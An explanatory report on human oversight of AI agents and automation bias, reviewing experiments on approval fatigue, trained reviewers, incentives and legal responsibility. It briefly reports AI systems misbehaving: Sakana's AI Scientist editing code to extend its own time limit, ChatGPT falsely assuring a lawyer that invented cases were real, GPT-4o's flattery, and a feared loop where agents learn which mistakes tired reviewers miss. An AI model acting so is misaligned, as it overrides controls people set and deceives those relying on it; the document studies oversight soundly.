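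The reasons people give for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users were therefore following the work, but this isn't evidence that they would notice a harmful command in time. The Decoder points out that both interruption rates are low, and even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. People who stay with an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with it from the start.

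In a direct test, researchers would plant dangerous actions in the sessions of experienced users and measure how many the users stopped before harm could occur. They would have to compare users who approve each step with users who watch the agent run.

### When reviewing everything is less safe

If a reviewer can read only a limited number of requests carefully, each harmless one uses attention that a dangerous one may need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with a software guard and a human reviewer. The guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to the reviewer.

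The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on how many actions the reviewer has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention slips. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% at 50 reviews and 20% at 65, where it stays.

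Suppose a dangerous action comes up when ℓ is 30. The reviewer has a 90% chance of catching it. If the guard had sent 20 more harmless actions first, ℓ would be 50 and the chance would be only 50%, and the extra reviews would have prevented no harm.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 57% |
| 25 | 64% (the safest share) | 42% |

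The 42% includes dangerous actions that the guard allowed by mistake. Partial review was still safer than full review because the reviewer caught more of what remained.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. The finding that the safest amount of review is less than the maximum follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. If the reviewer never tired, full review would be safest.

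The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, about two-thirds of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. In everyday work nearly all requests are harmless, so reviewing every request would waste more attention than in the simulation, but a guard would also have to pick out much rarer dangers. The simulation therefore gives a firm reason to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire, but the 64% figure doesn't show how much they should review.

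### Sending people fewer requests

Products already try to reduce the number of prompts, often by giving up some protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, found that every remedy in use either let the agent do more without asking or relied on a correctly configured sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer that limits what the agent can reach. It also found no commercial use of screening that adapts to the risk of each action. Anthropic's automated check does something close to that, and is now the default for many of its customers.

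Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

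| How the system decided | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who received 10 prompts blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who received 18, even though the model had passed all seven of those actions on to them. People who set their own rules did worst. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they could tell the assistant to allow it, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

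An 18-action session is too short to tire anyone much, so the experiment does not test whether fewer prompts would help a tired reviewer. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after random assignment, which weakens comparisons with that group. Unrequested actions can also be welcome, since nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

Even so, people in this experiment refused unrequested actions far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The prompts described each action in plain language, and people should have refused more than a third of the actions, so rarity was hardly a problem. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered most.

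Systems can also prompt users less often if mistakes are reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks for permission beforehand only when the agent requests access to something sensitive, such as a secret key. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the system held them for the user's final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

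This lets the user check once what the commands did, instead of guessing beforehand what each one will do. It can't undo leaks, such as that of a password, which made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the reports. The user also has to read the final list of changes with some care. At the invoice firm, holding each day's payments until the evening would give a clerk time to cancel a duplicate, but she would still have to find it.

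### Who supervises the check?

An automated check doesn't tire, but it changes what people have to look for. In Anthropic's March tests, the check missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If one agent action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), a check with those error rates would block about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones.

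A person reviewing the blocked actions would find a real danger in about one of every six, which is often enough to avoid most of the rare-target problem. The allowed actions, about 9,950 of them, would contain only one or two dangers, or roughly one in 6,000, so an auditor would be looking for something far rarer than before the check existed.

However, a developer can audit the check without reading everything it allows. The developer can feed it known dangerous commands and count how many it blocks, as airports test their screeners with planted images. Testing the check this way improves on supervising people, because the developer can run thousands of tests without relying on anyone's attention. But the tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of, so the developer also needs records of what went wrong in actual use. The 52 cases from employees' sessions are valuable for this reason,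 despite their small number.

Such tests also need repeating. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A check that worked well on one agent may therefore be less dependable on its successor.

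Some of the fatigue may move to a later stage. Anthropic reports that engineers at Adobe and the self-driving car company Nuro now run agents with the automated check and review the finished code. At Nuro, some agents work overnight and deliver their changes by morning. Yu and colleagues studied this kind of review and found that approval rose and effort fell. If the agents also produce more code, as they did among Anthropic's business customers, each reviewer has more to read. The new task is still easier in one respect, because a reviewer judges a complete change once instead of approving dozens of separate commands.

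Someone must also decide how cautious the check should be. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A stricter setting blocks more harmless work, which may lead users to switch the check off.

Anthropic's results suggest that engineering can reduce the risk from oversight fatigue. They are good evidence that sending people fewer requests can prevent more harm than it lets through, at least when reviewers are hurried and the commands are clearly dangerous. It is still unknown whether a better screen can keep reviewers attentive through a day of 200 requests, because the experiment by Hossain and colleagues was too short to tell.

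None of these experiments tested an engineer who reviews only a few high-stakes changes a week. She would have more time for each, but she might see dangerous changes so rarely that she stops expecting them. To test whether she still catches them, a company could occasionally plant a faulty change in her queue and use software to block it from reaching the live system.

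## Do training, staffing and review rules work better than technical controls?

Some governance controls help, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to work better than good product design. When researchers paid people for accuracy and showed them their mistakes, people rejected wrong AI advice more often but still accepted more than half of it. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Requiring someone to review every action achieves little by itself, and staff may be unable to comply if the product generates too many prompts.

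Training, staffing and review rules should face the same tests as technical controls. To judge a training course, for example, the invoice firm would have to compare clerks who took it with clerks who did not.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

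The doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The second group still had correct suggestions for three of the six cases, so if the scores average all six, the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. The doctors could ignore the suggestions, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used them.

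The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken the course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. The course may have halved the loss from 28 points to 14, or it may have had no effect. To find out, researchers would have to give wrong advice to both trained and untrained doctors.

An earlier companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all 60 of its participants, so it too has no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then practised with a chatbot. It notes that few studies have evaluated automation bias at that stage of medical training. The phishing trials did include untrained employees, and the lessons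 made little difference.

The content of a training course matters too, because sensible advice can mislead. Many employers tell staff to check an AI's sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also rated whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

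| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctors resisted the model's incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so answers with and without them may have differed in other ways. Even so, a doctor who looks for a supporting source and finds one may become too confident in a wrong answer. A better training course would teach people to look for evidence against the answer as well, though they might not do so on a busy day.

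### Paying people to be right

An employer can also reward accuracy. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studies "cognitive surrender", its term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong first answer. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

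In one experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no bonus or feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, after opening the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
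| Puzzles solved with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People relied on the advice more appropriately, following more of the good advice and less of the bad. Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 22 points, compared with 16 points for the forcing designs in the experiment with photographs of meals. The tasks differ too much to rank the two remedies, but here a governance control did at least as well as a leading interface design.

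The last row of the table is less encouraging. People with a bonus and feedback also became much better at solving puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for people without a bonus. The comparison is rough because the unaided figures come from a single puzzle per person, but it suggests that the bonus mainly made people try harder, and that wrong advice still kept them from much of what they could have achieved alone.

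Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied only the payment. They asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always answered them wrong. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and could say "I don't know" at no cost.

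In an experiment with 843 people, the payment had a modest effect on those who could consult the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They said "I don't know" to 8% of the questions, up from 2%, but paid participants without the AI did so 41% of the time. At those rates, paid participants with the AI lost about six cents a question on average. They would have lost nothing by declining to answer.

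Paying people for accuracy therefore seems to have little effect without feedback, which the invoice firm often lacks because nobody may notice a duplicate payment. To pay clerks for accuracy, the firm would first have to audit a sample of payments, and the vendor would have to record which clerk approved each one and what the screen displayed at the time.

### Requiring a person to check

The most common governance control is a rule that a person must review the AI's decisions. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate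 system can point to the official who signs off each decision.

Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, mainly responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Walter (2023) similarly concludes that regulators applying the EU's AI Act should rely on human monitors only in cases where those monitors have been shown to prevent harm.

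People can sometimes oversee algorithms, and Green discusses an example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong risk scores for some reports of child neglect, and the staff who screened the reports were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score looked odd.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for review to succeed. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and suitable intentions. The invoice firm could fail on any of these. If the payment has already gone out, the clerk has no power over it. A prompt that reads "release batch 4471" gives her no knowledge of what she is approving, two hundred prompts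 a day wear down her self-control, and a bonus for speed gives her the wrong intentions. The employer can fix the bonus, but it needs the vendor's help with power and knowledge, and probably with self-control.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested human review with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

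The warning made no clear difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a much higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The generic AI's bias still affected participants' choices. Participants tended to favour women without AI, men with the generic AI, and neither with the fair AI. Changing the model therefore removed the gender bias, which a warning and a human reviewer had failed to do, but the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. Frequent disagreement with an AI is poor evidence of good review, because people may override it in the wrong cases. Some participants overrode the fair AI to pick applicants who suited their own prejudices.

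The participants' pay worked against fairness. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following whichever AI they were given. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. An employer could easily provide the guidance, but nobody has shown that it would have changed the result.

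TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes another experiment in which reviewers followed the AI far more often. This variation supports Walter's advice to test reviewers in the particular job before relying on them.

Assigning experienced reviewers is a common refinement of the review rule, and some evidence supports it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong on more than half of these mammograms. The AI had been right on the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and was then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

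Review rules can also specify whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared these two orders among doctors. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. An employer who adds a reviewer to a good AI should therefore check whether the reviewer improves the result.

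### How many hours a review rule needs

Suppose the invoice firm's agent produces 600 approval prompts a day, and the firm has three clerks. The time they need is

hours a day = prompts × seconds per prompt ÷ 3,600.

Split among three clerks, 600 prompts take each clerk an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds per prompt, or six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes per prompt. A manager who requires at least two minutes on every payment therefore leaves all three clerks time for almost nothing else, and they will break the rule unless she hires more people.

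The firm could pay for the extra time. Suppose six of the 600 payments are wrong, and a quick look catches 30% of errors while a careful one catches 60%. Suppose also that the vendor could build a filter that sends clerks only the 60 most doubtful payments, including five of the six wrong ones.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Prompts | Time for each | Hours a day | Wrong payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
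| Quick review of everything | 600 | 30 seconds | 5 | 1.8 of 6 |
| Careful review of everything | 600 | 2 minutes | 20 | 3.6 of 6 |
| Careful review of doubtful payments | 60 | 2 minutes | 2 | 3.0 of 6 |

Carefully reviewing everything catches 1.8 more errors a day than quick review and takes 15 more hours. At £20 an hour, the extra time is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than about £167. The filter catches nearly as many errors in a tenth of the time. The real difference may be even smaller, because reviewers are unlikely to keep catching 60% of errors through six hours of reading prompts.

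The firm cannot get the same result with a rule telling clerks to concentrate on doubtful payments, because they would have to look at all 600 to find them. Someone has to build the filter into the software. If the product lets customers choose which payments need approval, the firm's managers can set the threshold themselves. Otherwise the vendor's engineers have decided how much attention each payment gets, regardless of the firm's policy.

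It is also unclear how much extra time helps. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, a 30-second limit on each puzzle reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% among people who could use the chatbot. But people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%), and accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot fell by a similar amount. More time seems to have helped people think without making them more suspicious of the AI. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that reliance on AI suggestions increased under time pressure and professional experience seemed to reduce it.

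### What developers and deployers can each do

Mitchell and colleagues recommend both kinds of measure and divide them between developers and deployers. They want developers to add friction at important moments, choose carefully which actions need sign-off, and build ways to monitor how well people review. Deployers would train their staff, schedule breaks and rotations, and design the reviewer's job, which includes choosing people with the right expertise, rewarding careful review, and making sure that nobody reviews output they would benefit from approving.

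Several of these measures work even when the reviewer's judgement is failing. A tired clerk may not realise that she needs a break, but her manager can schedule one in advance. If the software inserts a known error and she approves it, her manager can move her to other work without relying on her account of how alert she is.

Mitchell and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which an agent learns from tired users' approvals. They compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In the worst case, an agent could learn which mistakes its reviewers rarely check for and make those. Such a loop would weaken all of these measures.

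The update that made GPT-4o too flattering is a reason to take the loop seriously, although it did not involve approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also say that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct errors. But it could also weaken the loop, because tired users' approvals would have less influence on training.

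To break the loop, a developer would compare approvals with an independent measure of how well people review, such as the share of planted errors they catch. In training, it would then give little weight to approvals from reviewers who miss most of those errors. But the deployer manages the reviewers' work and may not want to share data about its staff.

Half of the proposals from Mitchell and colleagues are tools, but they argue that better tools would not make these workplace measures unnecessary. They say a better explanation is of limited use to someone whose judgement has weakened, and no screen can make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise. This is a good argument against relying on clearer screens alone. It is weaker against a tool that removes most of the prompts, as Anthropic's automated check does, because a clerk with 20 prompts a day has much less need of breaks and rotations.

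The staffing example equally supports the opposite point, that better management can't make up for a product that is too demanding for people. Mitchell and colleagues accept this and say that neither half of their programme is enough alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise argues that effective oversight requires designing people, technology and organisation together, and that human intervention can introduce risks of its own.

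### Which measures have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and tested none of their measures themselves. Other researchers have tested some of them, or something close.

| Measure | Evidence so far | What it needs from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for accuracy, with quick feedback | Good in short experiments; people still accepted most wrong advice (Shaw and Nave) | A record of decisions, matched to later outcomes |
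| Rewards for accuracy alone | Small improvement (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Little |
| Experienced reviewers | Less misled than beginners, but wrong more often than right (Sánchez) | Facts that an expert can check |
| Training in judging AI output | Does not make people immune; its own effect is unmeasured in the trial by Qazi and colleagues | Errors that a trained person could spot |
| A rule that someone must review | Did not prevent discrimination (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Few prompts, with enough information and time to act |
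| Recording one's own answer first | Mixed across tasks | A screen that withholds the AI's answer |
| Planted errors | Routine in airport screening; effect on people who review AI agents unknown | Software that plants errors and stops them from doing harm |
| Regular unaided work | Pilots with recent practice flew more accurately, though nobody assigned the practice at random | A way to switch the AI off for some tasks |
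| Breaks, rotations and shifts | Plausible, because attention fades within about half an hour on a quiet watch | Work that can wait or pass to someone else |
| Separating reviewers from those who benefit | An argument, with no test by Mitchell and colleagues | Little |

Two of the monitoring ideas are new in the paper, so there is no evidence for them yet. One is to track whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to track whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

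The measures that depend least on the product mostly address people's motives. An employer can stop paying staff for speed, or bar managers from approving payments they want made, without the vendor's help. These changes are inexpensive and probably worth making before anyone has run a trial, as long as they don't replace a safeguard that has worked.

The other measures all depend on the product to some degree, mandatory review most of all. None has worked as well as Anthropic's automated check did against plainly dangerous commands, although nobody has tested the best of them on the same task. For errors that no software can detect, rewards and feedback have worked about as well as the better screens, and a firm could use both.

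The invoice firm should find out how many prompts the agent produces on a normal day, and whether the vendor can change that number, before it writes a review rule. If the agent produces 600 and the vendor can't change that, the firm has to choose between hiring more clerks, giving the agent less work and accepting that clerks will only glance at most payments.

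## Who becomes responsible when a risk is called a governance problem?

In practice, calling a risk a governance problem usually leaves the developer to warn about errors, the deployer to train and supervise staff, and the person who approved the output to answer for the result, although it does not change anyone's legal duties. Part of this division makes sense, because the deployer controls things that the developer cannot. The rest gives work to people for whom preventing an error is much harder. The EU AI Act makes developers responsible for some of the problem, but the relevant rules cover only certain uses and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

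### How the duty to check reaches the user

At the invoice firm, four short texts would be enough to pass the duty to catch errors down to the clerk. The vendor prints "may contain errors" under each match and, in its terms of use, tells the customer to verify matches before paying. The firm repeats this instruction to staff in its AI policy, and the clerk signs a form to confirm that she has read the policy. None of these texts makes a duplicate payment easier to spot, but when one goes out, the vendor can point to its terms and the firm to its policy, while the clerk can't pass the responsibility to anyone else.

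Real terms of use work similarly. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. It also capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, although local law can override such a cap.

meinGPT, a small vendor, divides responsibility among three parties in its *Responsibility Model (Vendor, Customer, User)*. The vendor is responsible for security, settings, and openness about data flows and limits. The customer writes policies and trains people. Users must "critically review outputs". The vendor does not promise to make errors easy to notice, so users have to review outputs with whatever the screen shows them.

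Marketing can also suggest that users have more control than they do. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, quotes OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control". OpenAI said this was because ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

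Some developers accept that the cause lies partly in their own products. According to Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, people accept wrong output "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". Microsoft's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives product teams questions for finding the risk in a particular feature, three design goals for reducing it, and questions to ask users when testing the result. If design is typically the cause, reminding users to check the output leaves most of the problem in place.

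Vendors still have reason to add the reminder. It may make people slightly more careful, as a disclaimer did on the law-school questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment. It also gives the vendor evidence that the customer knew about the risk, which is useful in a dispute even if no clerk reads the reminder.

### The lawyers who cited invented cases

The best-known penalty for unchecked AI output came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in New York federal court. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and in March 2023 his firm filed a brief citing several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it replied that the decision was real and could be found in the standard legal databases.

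In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm a total of $5,000. LoDuca had signed the brief. Castel wrote that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but that court rules make them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He fined them for more than overreliance, because he found that they had acted in bad faith and had kept defending the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them.

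OpenAI was not a party to the case, and the judge did not order it to do anything, although its model had produced the fake decisions and then a false assurance that one of them was real. ChatGPT's opening screen carried a warning that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", but a reader would be unlikely to guess from this that it might make up an entire judgment. Schwartz told the court he had not realised that it could.

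The judge's decision is easy to defend. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and knows what is at stake, and the profession already required the check. OpenAI could also have prevented the error, but less easily, because ChatGPT had no database of court decisions to search at the time. A product with such a database can look up every citation before displaying it. The vendor would have to build that check only once, while lawyers must repeat their own checks for every brief.

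Fines have not ended the problem. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists hundreds of later court cases involving invented material. The count does not show that fines have no effect, because more lawyers now use AI, but it is a reason not to rely on fines alone.

### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who operate automated systems often serve as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This tends to happen when the operator is closest to the failure and formally in charge but has little real control over the system.

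Elish cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts blamed on the operators. They had not realised that a valve was stuck open, because they took a light on the control panel to mean that it was shut. The light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Like the "pilot errors" that Chapanis investigated, the mistake was partly caused by a fault in the equipment.

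Passi and Singh apply Elish's argument to AI agents, using fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four parts:

- knowing what the system can and cannot do
- seeing what it is doing
- being able to control it
- stepping in before a failure does harm

In their view, developers and policymakers concentrate on ways of stepping in, such as pause buttons, approval prompts and undo options, which are of little use without the other three.

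Even a control that the user has set may fail. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. During the company's own tests, when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. A user who had set the limit carefully would have had little reason to expect this.

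Elish's argument fits some cases better than others. Schwartz was not much of a crumple zone, since he had the means and the time to check. A clerk who receives the prompt "release batch 4471" two hundred times a day has neither. An investigator can tell from her signature that she was formally in charge, but not whether she could have caught the mistake.

One counterargument is that the organisation using an AI system knows its own work best and should therefore carry the main duties. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who compares chatbot makers to makers of solar cells, who are not responsible for what happens to coal miners. On this view, a call centre that adopts chatbots is responsible for its own workers because it decides how their jobs will change. The expert was writing about unemployment, but the reasoning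 also applies well to deskilling, since only the employer can give a clerk time to practise. It is less convincing for overreliance, because the vendor designs the screen where the mistake happens.

This is a reason to give the employer duties rather than blame the employee. Passi and Singh also want deployers to have duties. They recommend that an organisation assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it, and that it secure a right to the relevant records and an independent review after an incident. Without the agent's logs, the invoice firm could not tell whether a wrong payment began with an inattentive clerk or a misleading summary, and the clerk would be easier to blame.

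### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act divides the work of oversight between developers and deployers. These are the main provisions as the EU adopted them in 2024:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Which systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop it | High-risk |
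| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | High-risk |
| 4 | Both | Take measures to give staff a sufficient level of AI literacy | All |

Article 14 treats overreliance as partly a design problem. Before selling a system, developers must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provision on automation bias is weaker. It requires developers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the tendency, which a developer might try to satisfy with a paragraph in the manual. Awareness may achieve little, since participants in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed a biased AI as often as a fair one despite a warning. But a prompt reading only "release batch 4471" would still be hard to defend, because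 a manual would not excuse a system that nobody could oversee effectively.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions deskilling or fatigue. But a deployer would struggle to show that reviewers who had forgotten how to do the work had the "necessary competence", and "necessary support" could plausibly include a manageable number of prompts. No court has ruled on these readings, because the duties are not yet in force.

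Articles 14 and 26 are also narrow in scope. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include hiring, credit scoring and education, but not matching invoices or helping a lawyer with research. The two articles would therefore not help the invoice clerk, and they would not have covered Schwartz's use of ChatGPT even if the Act had applied in New York.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus package. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the omnibus postponed the main deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left their human oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the omnibus simplified obligations for smaller organisations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks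 the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For human oversight, the delay matters most, because the Act does not require developers to design for oversight until the deadline.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act had applied since February 2025. In its original omnibus proposal, the European Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies and instead have itself and national governments encourage AI literacy. Companies still using the 2024 wording should therefore check it against the amended Act.

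The law can also treat a deployer as a developer. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), this happens when the deployer puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies the system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. For example, if the invoice firm used its agent's records to rank clerks for promotion, it might have to meet the design duties itself, because evaluating workers is a high-risk use.

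American state laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, address much larger harms. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Overreliance, deskilling and fatigue would count under that definition only if they helped cause a disaster on that scale. These laws therefore do not require a developer to improve an approval screen or help a customer's staff stay in practice.

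### What 272 experts thought

The study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues is the largest so far to ask experts who should deal with AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can change their answers after seeing what the others said and why. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, and experts mostly skipped those outside their expertise.

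Seven groups were rated from 1 to 5 on how responsible they were for each risk and how vulnerable they were to it. Developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Users were rated moderately responsible at most. Users and members of the public affected by AI received vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while developers usually received 3 or 4.

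"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when experts named the three risks that worried them most, but only 20th by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry about prominent risks outside their own field, or care about harms that the severity scale missed. The scale mostly described large or sudden harms, such as deaths, financial losses and infrastructure failures, so experts may have struggled to rate a slow loss of judgement. They rated health care's vulnerability to overreliance at 4 out of 5. The category includes emotional dependence on AI as well as acceptance of wrong output.

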